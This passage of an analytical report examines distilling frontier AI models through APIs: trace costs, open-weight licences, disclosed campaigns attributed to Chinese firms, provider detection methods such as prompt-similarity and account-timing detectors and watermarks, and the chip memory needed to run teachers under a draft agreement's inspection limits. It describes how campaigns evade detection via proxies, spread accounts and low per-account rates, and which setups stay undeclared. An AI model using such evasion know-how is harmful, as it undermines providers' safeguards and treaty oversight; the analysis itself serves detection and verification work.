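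Hiding the reasoning doesn't stop distillation, but how much it weakens distillation is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues did not train any student on the teachers' actual reasoning. The explanations in their comparison were written for a reader and may differ greatly from the reasoning the teacher actually used. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on complete R1 traces, scored 90.6% on MATH-500, more than eleven points above the best Qwen result here, even though R1 is a much older teacher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, that student started from a Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics, so the missing reasoning can explain only part of the difference.

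The method also costs more per problem because each example takes several calls, and with a closed teacher the buyer would pay for hidden reasoning in every call. If each problem took seven calls, each as long as the single call in the standard job, the job would cost seven times as much. Yu and colleagues leave reducing the number of calls to future work. They also tried breaking the steps down further, but this added little.

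Buyers may get slightly better value by keeping some replies with wrong final answers, as with Li and colleagues' search traces. Students trained on unfiltered examples did better than those trained only on examples with correct answers. On a test of school mathematics, adding wrong-answer examples raised scores by 0.6 to 1.5 points when most of their intermediate steps were sound, but lowered scores when few were valid.

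Training on answers without reasoning traces can even damage a student that already knows how to reason. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) further trained four small open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning trace. The models quickly became less likely to write out their reasoning before answering. Their final answers often stayed reasonable, and in several cases the models still did well when they reasoned first, so testing only the final answers would have missed much of the change.

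Twist and colleagues largely prevented this by leaving the missing reasoning out of the training calculation, so the student was no longer rewarded for skipping it. This preserves the student's existing habit of reasoning, but it can't add the teacher's way of working through a problem, which is what a buyer of frontier traces would most want.

### Open models on someone else's chips

A buyer can get the complete trace, still without needing any chips, from a hosting company that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one API, includes reasoning text in its replies by default if the model provides it, and charges for it as output. At LLMBase's price for MiniMax M3, a complete 8,000-token trace costs about 1.1 cents. Many university groups could afford the $8,992 for the standard job, which is under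 2% of the price of the sixteen H100s that the draft agreement would allow without inspection.

The buyer gives up access to the most capable closed models. That may matter less than it seems, since Guha et al. and Raoof et al. both found that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. A closed teacher is more likely to be worth its price for problems where no open model can produce a correct trace.

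The hosting company usually has no reason to object. It earns money on every token, and a new student model doesn't threaten its business in the way it might threaten Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The developer of the model has already published the weights, often under a licence that permits this use:

- DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, and expressly permits distillation.
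- Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no restriction on training with a model's outputs.
- Meta is stricter. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade the use of outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1 it has allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

OpenAI therefore lets people train a student that would compete with its models on traces from gpt-oss-120b, but not on traces from GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers revise their terms between releases, as Meta did, so the next version's licence may differ. A host can also add its own conditions.

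A hosting company could recognise a large distillation job as easily as Anthropic could, because it has the same kind of billing records, but it has little commercial reason to look. An agreement meant to detect such jobs would have to require hosts to keep those records and report on them. The draft agreement would cut off outside countries from models behind APIs, and that measure would have to cover hosts of open models as well as developers of closed ones.

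## How providers detect distillation through an API

For each request, a provider can see the full text of the prompt, the account, the payment method, the time, the IP address (the network address of the sending computer) and metadata such as the name of the software that sent it. A single request rarely reveals its purpose. A student, a textbook publisher and a company collecting training data might all use the same words to ask for a worked solution to a maths problem.

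Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might want the same thing. Anthropic treats the prompt as a sign of distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

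Providers can look for distillation in the content of prompts and in links between accounts. A distiller needs huge numbers of questions in the subjects the student model has to learn, usually in a fixed format, so its prompts indicate its purpose. Shared payment cards, addresses and timing indicate that one operator runs many accounts. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because a tutoring company also sends repetitive maths questions, and any large business may spread its work over several accounts.

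### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. One such service ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

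Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of 667 per account. If every exchange were as long as a trace in the standard job, 667 of them would cost about $214 at the current price of Fable 5.2, less than half the monthly cap of Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The average account's spending would therefore not have attracted attention. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

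Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details differ by company:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company.
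- Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. It caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

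Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check these attributions.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives much larger numbers and adds Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI). The last column of the table shows each count divided by the 800,000 requests in the standard job.

| Company | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Multiple of the standard job |
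|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 189 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 29 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
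| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 15 |

The last column overstates some of these campaigns because a single agentic trace can take dozens of exchanges. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were mostly about programming agents. If they came in sequences of 33, the *IdeaTrail* average, they would make about 390,000 traces, half as many as in the standard job.

Other exchanges may never have become traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these replies for training, but it would have needed them to serve its customers anyway.

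The September report also shows that traffic per account can vary widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which hardly any human user could match. In the Moonshot case, 5,380 accounts carried almost 300,000 forwarded requests in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts averaged about thirteen per day, so a provider that looked only for heavy users would have missed both Moonshot and Xiaomi.

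Xiaomi's campaign is more useful for judging the standard job, since it was only half as large and Anthropic still found it. Anthropic may have found it partly because Xiaomi shared accounts with Alibaba. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba moved to a second group, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A much larger campaign can expose a small one that uses the same busy proxy network.

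Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and nobody outside the company has audited its counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, makes the same point despite sharing Anthropic's concern. It adds up Anthropic's February and June disclosures to at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, and calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. The total excludes the September figures, and adding them would count some traffic twice because the June and September disclosures both cover Alibaba in May.

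### The joint advisory

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations on 8 September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the firms' strategy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April had accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns.

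"Billions of tokens" is a modest volume, since the standard job alone is 6.4 billion and a single company could run it in a week. It is also low compared with Anthropic's numbers. At only 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 151 billion tokens. The agencies may have meant a minimum or counted only part of the traffic.

The advisory is unusually specific about which models each firm copied, so some of it can be tested. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later:

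| Model on the list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these models can have taught the original R1. The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" for later versions as well. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, so Claude 3.7, for example, could have contributed to the R1 update. This doesn't explain the last three models in the table, which also came out after the period the agencies give. Two other names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product.

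The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b with the same permissive licence. Moonshot could use it as a teacher without committing fraud or breaking any terms.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. It does, but the tokens probably cost little in comparison. Even at the $75 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 4.1, ten billion tokens would cost $750,000. The objection makes more sense if it refers to what the American companies had spent on developing the teacher models.

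The campaigns could still have happened despite these errors. Anthropic's reports accuse five of the same six firms, all except StepFun. But the agencies may have relied on Anthropic for some of their evidence, so the two accounts may not be independent. The published list is close to useless for determining whether R1 was a product of illicit distillation.

### How China and the critics replied

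Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said that China's AI had come from self-reliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not answer any of the claims about particular companies, and knew of no public answer from those companies by 10 September. A week later, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

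The closest DeepSeek has come to a response is an older remark in its R1 paper about OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages, but that remark doesn't address an organised campaign through fake accounts.

Some American commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic after its February disclosure, as *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports. They noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and that it faced a separate case over collecting text from Reddit. In their view, Anthropic was objecting to treatment it had given others. Lichtenberg describes a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

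Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. SCSP separates acceptable from unacceptable distillation by authorisation, that is, by whether somebody used deception or got around access controls. This test works well for stolen credit cards and false identities, which are wrong whatever the purpose, but less well for a customer who pays under its own name and then trains a model on the replies. That customer has broken a contract, but a competitor wrote it. A developer who trains on web pages full of AI text may have done nothing wrong.

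Observers also disagree about how much distillation has helped. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine progress and that benchmark scores can't separate that progress from gains due to copying. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, said such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

An inspector can ignore most of this argument, because an agreement that limits AI computing would presumably cover what a student model can do and how it gained those capabilities, whether or not its developer had permission to distill the teacher.

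### How accurate detection is

Providers publish little about their methods, but independent researchers have tested similar ones.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge prompts in batches of 1,500. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar prompts get similar numbers. The detector then compares the batch with a sample of ordinary traffic:

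difference = (mean similarity within the ordinary sample) + (mean similarity within the batch) − 2 × (mean similarity between the two)

If the batch is ordinary traffic, the three means are about the same and the result is close to zero. Distillation prompts resemble each other more than they resemble the sample, so a batch of them gives a higher result. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only ordinary traffic, so a provider wouldn't need examples of earlier attacks.

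They tried this on fourteen pairings of attack and normal prompts. The table compares it with PRADA, an older detector they adapted to the same task.

| Share of attack prompts in the batch | New detector raises alarm | PRADA raises alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| All | 100% | 77.8% |

The detector catches 59% of batches when only 75 of the 1,500 prompts belong to the attack, but a large job gives the provider many chances to notice it. If the standard job made up 5% of some stream of traffic, it would be spread over more than 10,000 batches, and a 59% alarm rate would be hard to overlook next to the usual 0.3%. The real result could be worse, since 59% is an average over different attacks and the detector may miss some kinds nearly every time. Attack prompts built from encyclopedia text were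 harder to catch than those with a fixed template.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is probably too low for actual customers, because Liu and colleagues drew their innocent batches from the same pool of prompts as the ordinary sample. A law firm's traffic doesn't look like a random sample of everybody's traffic, so a provider that tested each customer separately would get more false alarms.

Even a good content test finds only some of the accounts in a distillation campaign. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier study by Khilar in which such a test flagged 12% to 31% of the accounts that were working together. Nearly all the accounts it flagged were working with others, but most of the accounts doing so had sent nothing distinctive enough to be flagged.

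Khilar therefore looked at timing. Suppose that eight programs share forty accounts, and that each program waits for an answer before it sends the next question. However the programs choose among the accounts, no more than eight can be busy at once, and the number hardly changes, because a program that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Forty independent people would behave differently. Sometimes three would be active and sometimes fifteen. To measure this, Khilar divides the variation in the total by the sum of the variations of the individual accounts:

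R = variance of the number of busy requests in the group ÷ sum of the variances for each account

Independent accounts give an R of about 1, and accounts that take turns give less.

The method works best once a provider has some suspects. Khilar started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and used timing to rank all the others. After twenty minutes of traffic, the chance that a random member of the campaign ranked above a random outsider was between 92% and 100% for several types of campaign, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests included up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service, with artificial campaigns added. Among the real accounts, the method also found two groups, one of 46 and one of 56, that appeared to be relays.

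Timing analysis worked less well when there were no suspect accounts to start from. A search of the commercial data for certain hidden groups failed, so some other signal has to identify suspects first. In Khilar's words, timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why". A legitimate company that shares one queue of work among several accounts produces the same pattern as a distiller.

Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it often bans distillation accounts less than two hours after they start, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate refers to requests, the system would flag fewer than 1,000 of every million innocent ones. Anthropic's figures don't include the share of distillation it fails to catch, which is hard to measure because the company would need to know about the campaigns it missed.

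Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This figure has the same problem, because traffic that Anthropic no longer recognises as distillation would also look like a reduction. The figure may also leave out jobs that collect ordinary answers, since the statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is about reasoning tokens.

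### What providers can do about it

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for anomalies, alter their responses to suspected distillers, and share what they know. According to CyberInsider's summary, the warning signs they list include new accounts that reach their usage limits at once, activity around the clock, and business-sized traffic from consumer subscriptions.

In practice, providers start with identity checks. Anthropic can require account holders to verify their identity when there are signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes each fake account more expensive to set up and replace. The checks do little against a real company that is willing to give its name, although they would give an inspector a name to start from.

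Sharing indicators matters because, according to the agencies, the firms deliberately spread their requests over several providers. Each firm then looks like a modest customer to any one provider. If two providers compare payment details or network addresses, they may be able to link the accounts, and Anthropic says this helped with some of its attributions in February. ASIS International reports that the White House has also said it will pass on information to American AI companies. Such sharing reduces privacy, since most of the records belong to customers who have done nothing wrong.

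A provider can also leave the account open but make its outputs less useful for training. The mildest way is to replace the full reasoning with a summary, because this treats every customer the same. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic tested the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student was still capable at programming, despite scoring 8.6 points lower. Without the score of the same student before training, it's hard to say how much of the benefit the summaries removed.

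The agencies suggest going further by subtly degrading the replies to suspected distillers. A student trained on those replies would learn the errors, and its developer might not notice until much later. But the agencies also report that the firms run quality checks to detect such changes. The provider also has to be very sure of its suspicion, because an honest customer wouldn't know to complain about the worse answers and could rely on them. An engineer, for example, could build on a faulty calculation. A customer who is banned can see that it has happened and appeal.

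Providers can also watermark the teacher's text to leave evidence of distillation. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every position, and the teacher favours one half too slightly for readers to notice. A student that trains on enough of this text may pick up the same preference, and the provider can then test for it by having the student write and counting the favoured words.

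If the student chooses favoured words 51% of the time, 100,000 words of its output will contain about 51,000 of them, where chance would give about 50,000. The standard deviation is 158, so the excess is more than six standard deviations, and chance would produce an excess that large less than once in a billion tries. If the preference were only 50.1%, the same confidence would take about ten million words. A weaker trace therefore takes much more text to detect, and the trace weakens when a developer mixes the teacher's text with other data or has another model rewrite it. The provider also has to add the watermark before anyone copies the text.

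Without a watermark, a provider can still compare a student's common phrases, answer layout and characteristic mistakes with those of several possible teachers. This is weaker evidence, since models that share training data resemble each other anyway, and a student may have had several teachers. Like a watermark, this comparison can at best show that a teacher's text got into the student's training data, and only the provider's logs or the developer's records can show how it got there.

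All of this costs the provider money. By 许's account, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers (one trillion tokens is about 156 standard jobs), and it acknowledges that doing nothing would have been easier. If an agreement relied on providers to report distillation, they would have to give up good customers to comply, and some would look for it less carefully than Anthropic does.

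### Would a provider notice the standard job?

A provider is likely to eventually notice a distillation campaign that involves millions of exchanges. Such campaigns need either a few accounts with extreme traffic or thousands of accounts with something in common, and Anthropic has repeatedly found both kinds. They also last for weeks, which gives the provider time to connect one suspicious account with the rest.

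It is much harder to judge whether a provider would detect a job of a few hundred thousand requests. Providers have caught some. Besides the DeepSeek and Xiaomi cases, Google noticed campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, as Fox News reported. But nobody can count the jobs that went undetected, so these three successes are compatible with a detection rate of 90% or of 10%.

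The known cases are also unusual because most of the accused firms are in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. They had to use false identities and proxies, which left much of the evidence. A company in a permitted country that paid its own bills would leave no such evidence. If it ran the standard job on one account, the provider would almost certainly notice the spending but, at a guess, might have no better than an even chance of recognising the job as distillation.

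Buying existing conversations is even harder to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from third parties who had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Real users had sent those requests for ordinary purposes, so the traffic showed no distillation pattern. Bought transcripts could supply part of a dataset, but they are a poor substitute for standard distillation because the buyer can't choose the questions.

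How quickly a provider detects distillation matters as much as how likely it is to detect it, because the buyer keeps any text saved before a ban. The MiniMax campaign had reached millions of exchanges by the time Anthropic disclosed it. An account in Anthropic's Scale tier can receive 96 million tokens in two hours. A buyer banned at that point would have 12,000 traces, which is 1.5% of the standard job but twelve times as many as s1K contains.

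## The memory needed to run an open-weight teacher

The memory needed to run an open-weight teacher is the sum of three terms:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + KV cache + overhead

The first term is the size of the weights. The KV cache holds intermediate results for every text the model is working on, so it grows with the length and number of traces. Overhead covers temporary results and the software itself, and a tenth of total memory is a reasonable allowance for it. vLLM is a popular open-source program that runs language models, and its setup guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* mostly sets it to use 90% or 95% of a chip's memory.

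DeepSeek released R1 with one byte (8 bits) per parameter, so its weights take about 671 GB. A standard server has eight H100s with 640 GB in total, which is too little for the weights alone. Two such servers have 1,280 GB, which is enough. The H200, a later version of the same chip, has 141 GB, so one server with eight of them has 1,128 GB and can also run R1. The documentation of SGLang, another program for running models, lists both configurations for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same design as R1.

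Converting the weights to 16 bits would double their size to 1,342 GB without adding any information. That size exceeds the draft agreement's memory limit and, according to SGLang's documentation, requires sixteen H200s or thirty-two H100s. An operator might still convert the weights to run them on older chips such as the A100, which can't compute in R1's 8-bit format.

### Why 37 billion parameters are not enough

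R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but the operator can't load just those, because the selection usually changes from one token to the next. Most of R1's layers contain 256 small networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router selects eight experts for each token, which also passes through one expert that all tokens share.

Suppose that the router spreads tokens evenly. The chance that a token skips a particular expert is then 31/32, and the chance that a hundred tokens all skip it is

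(31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

So a single step that adds one token to each of a hundred traces uses about 96% of the experts. Real routing is less even, but with several hundred traces in progress, each step uses almost all the parameters.

The design needs less computation but more memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training computation for V3, the model on which R1 is based, at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. V3 needs about a tenth of the computation but has 1.7 times as many parameters to store. Limited memory therefore constrains a mixture of experts much more than limited computing power does.

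### The KV cache

While it writes a trace, a model refers back to all the earlier tokens. For each of them it has computed lists of numbers called keys and values, and the software keeps these in memory so that the model needn't compute them again for every new token. In R1, each of the 61 layers stores 512 numbers that summarise a token's keys and values and 64 that help to encode its position. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

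(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

An 8,000-token trace therefore needs 0.56 GB when complete. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the same calculation and adds that storing the cache at 8 bits would ideally halve the memory needed.

This is small for such a large model. Zhao and colleagues give 516,096 bytes per token for Llama-3.1 405B, which comes to 4.1 GB for the same trace. Llama stores separate keys and values for several groups of attention heads, the parallel units that process earlier text, whereas all of DeepSeek's heads share one summary. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) attributes a roughly fivefold saving to this sharing.

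Agentic traces take far more memory. An average *IdeaTrail* research trace is 78,792 tokens long and would take up 5.5 GB of R1's cache, as much as ten maths traces.

### How many traces fit on sixteen H100s

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. Setting aside a tenth for overhead and 671 GB for weights leaves 481 GB for the cache. That is enough for about 860 complete traces of 8,000 tokens each, if the software divides the cache perfectly among the chips.

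Simple software usually splits a model over several chips by giving each chip some of the attention heads. All of R1's heads use the same cached summary, so every chip has to keep a copy of the whole cache. Each H100 has 30 GB free after its share of the weights and overhead, so the chips together can hold only about 50 traces.

For large batches, SGLang's documentation instead recommends having each chip handle the attention for its own set of traces. This reduces the duplication, but every chip then needs a copy of the attention weights. R1 has roughly 11 billion attention parameters, so fifteen extra copies take about 170 GB.

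| Complete 8,000-token traces that fit | Sixteen H100s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip copies the whole cache | 50 | 75 |
| Every chip copies the attention weights | 550 | 470 |
| No copying (theoretical maximum) | 860 | 610 |

The middle row is the most realistic for a competent operator. The actual number of traces that fit could be higher, because traces start short and grow. If they start at different times, their average length at any moment is about half the final length, so nearly twice as many fit. Storing the cache at 8 bits would double the number again.

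The cluster's speed depends largely on how many traces it generates at once. During decode, reading memory takes longer than calculating, as Zhao and colleagues explain. To extend a single trace by one token, the chips must read about 37 GB of weights. To extend 550 traces by one token each, they read nearly all 671 GB, which is about 1.2 GB per token, plus an average of 0.28 GB for each trace's cache. Each token therefore requires about a twenty-fifth as much reading as it would with a single trace.

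An inspector who knows only the number of chips could therefore misjudge the number of traces in progress by a factor of ten. The software settings, which a running server records in its logs, would narrow the estimate.

### Storing weights in 4 bits

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. It multiplies each 4-bit value by its block's scaling factor to recover the approximate weight. The sixteen values can then be closer together in blocks with small weights than in blocks with large ones.

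R1's parameters take 336 GB at half a byte each. The scaling factors and any layers left at higher precision add to this. SGLang's documentation lists eight H100s or four H200s for 4-bit versions of the DeepSeek-V3 design, half the number needed at 8 bits. vLLM (2026) describes running a 4-bit DeepSeek model on two GB300s, which are newer chips with 288 GB each.

The rounding introduces errors, and a long chain of reasoning has many steps where an error could change the answer. How much accuracy R1 loses depends on the conversion method and on which layers stay at higher precision. A developer who checks answers can tolerate a small loss. If the yield fell from 50% to 48%, the teacher would have to write about 4% more traces, and the cluster could make up that time by using the extra space for cache. A loss concentrated in the hardest problems would be worse, because the teacher might find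 no correct answers to them, and average scores on easy tests would not reveal the problem.

Developers release the newest models with 4-bit weights, so the question of how much 4-bit storage reduces quality has largely disappeared. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, simulating the rounding so that the model learned to compensate for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score of 93.5% for the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with 4-bit weights can evidently reason about as well as closed models of the same generation.

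### The strongest open models in late 2026

R1 is now almost two years old, and the best open teachers today are much larger. The table shows how much memory R1 and some of its successors need. A server counts as "under" if it is within both of the draft agreement's limits, 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Published files | Smallest documented server at published precision | Against the limits |
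|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 671 GB | 8 H200 | Under both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 865 to 893 GB | 8 H200 | Under both |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB | 8 B300 or 8 MI355X | Over both |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | probably as K3 | probably as K3 | Over both |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as R1 but fits on the same server, mainly because DeepSeek stores the model's experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. The smaller file size is for the April 2026 preview. The August release includes an extra module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check.

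File sizes can be confusing this close to a limit. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives 832 GiB for the August release, which is the same as vLLM's 893 GB, because a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. A figure of 960 GB also appears in one part of vLLM's guide and in a tutorial by the cloud company Hyperstack. Hyperstack runs the model on two servers with eight H100s each. Those sixteen chips are exactly at both limits, so this cluster could stay undeclared.

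NVIDIA has tested V4-Pro on even fewer chips, four GB300s, after converting the model's experts to its own 4-bit format. Together the four chips have 1,152 GB of memory and count as about ten H100-equivalents, so they too are under both limits.

Kimi K3 is too large for a machine with eight B200s, which have 1,536 GB of memory in total. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, lists the model's files at 1,561 GB, which is 25 GB too many. An estimate of half a byte per parameter gives only 1,400 GB because it leaves out the 4-bit format's scaling factors and the extra space taken by layers at higher precision.

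According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model "can barely fit" on a server of eight B300s, although its files leave 743 GB of the server's 2,304 GB free. Copied layers and working memory probably take up much of that space, as they do with R1. The alternatives are eight of AMD's MI355X chips, at least sixteen B200s, or, according to Spheron, thirty-two H100s. All of these exceed both limits.

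TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the November release of K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it should need the same memory. It also performs close to the best closed models on some kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of programming in a terminal.

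An analyst can estimate the memory needed for a model that isn't in the table from its parameter count. V4-Pro and K3 take 0.54 to 0.56 GB per billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would take about 550 GB in a similar format, or at least 1,000 GB at 8 bits. With a tenth of memory reserved, the largest 4-bit model that fits within 1,280 GB has about two trillion parameters, and it would leave almost no room for traces.

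### Smaller caches in the new designs

The newer models also use less memory per trace. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each layer keeps the last 128 tokens in full and merges older ones into summaries. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes two kinds of layer, one that compresses the older tokens by a factor of 4 and one that compresses them by a factor of 128. With about thirty layers of each kind, an 8,000-token trace takes up about 70,000 cache entries, compared with 488,000 for R1. The entries are also smaller because the model stores them at 8 bits.

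NVIDIA's setups for V4-Pro can hold about 3.1 million tokens on the GPUs, or nearly 390 standard traces. The operator can extend this with CPU memory, because the model reads only a small part of its lightly compressed text at each step and the rest can be stored there. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports that this raises capacity by up to three times for long texts.

Kimi K3 saves memory in another way. Of its 93 layers, 69 summarise all earlier text in a block of fixed size, and only 24 keep an entry for every token. Each block is as large as the ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens, so the design saves most on long traces, such as those in agentic data. If a block equals 3,000 tokens, an 8,000-token maths trace takes about 80% as many entries as in R1, and an average *IdeaTrail* trace takes about 44%.

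These savings let a given server handle more traces, but they barely change the smallest server that can run the model, which is largely determined by the weights. The smallest server is also seldom the most efficient. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) attributes much of the speed of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB300 system to spreading the experts over more chips.

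### Which limit each chip reaches first

The next table shows how many chips of each type an operator could keep together without crossing either limit. It uses the manufacturers' 16-bit figures for computing power, not the doubled rates they advertise for models with many zeros.

| Chip | Memory each | H100-equivalents each | Most chips within both limits | Their total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
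| H100 | 80 GB | 1.0 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.0 | 9 | 1,269 GB |
| A100 (80 GB) | 80 GB | 0.3 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| H20 | 96 GB | 0.15 | 13 | 1,248 GB |
| L40S | 48 GB | 0.4 | 26 | 1,248 GB |
| MI300X | 192 GB | 1.3 | 6 | 1,152 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 2.3 | 6 | 1,152 GB |
| B300, GB300 | 288 GB | 2.3 to 2.5 | 4 | 1,152 GB |
| MI355X | 288 GB | 2.5 | 4 | 1,152 GB |

Memory is the tighter limit for every chip except the H100, which reaches both the memory and computing limits at sixteen chips. Thirteen H20s fill the memory allowance but have only as much computing power as two H100s.

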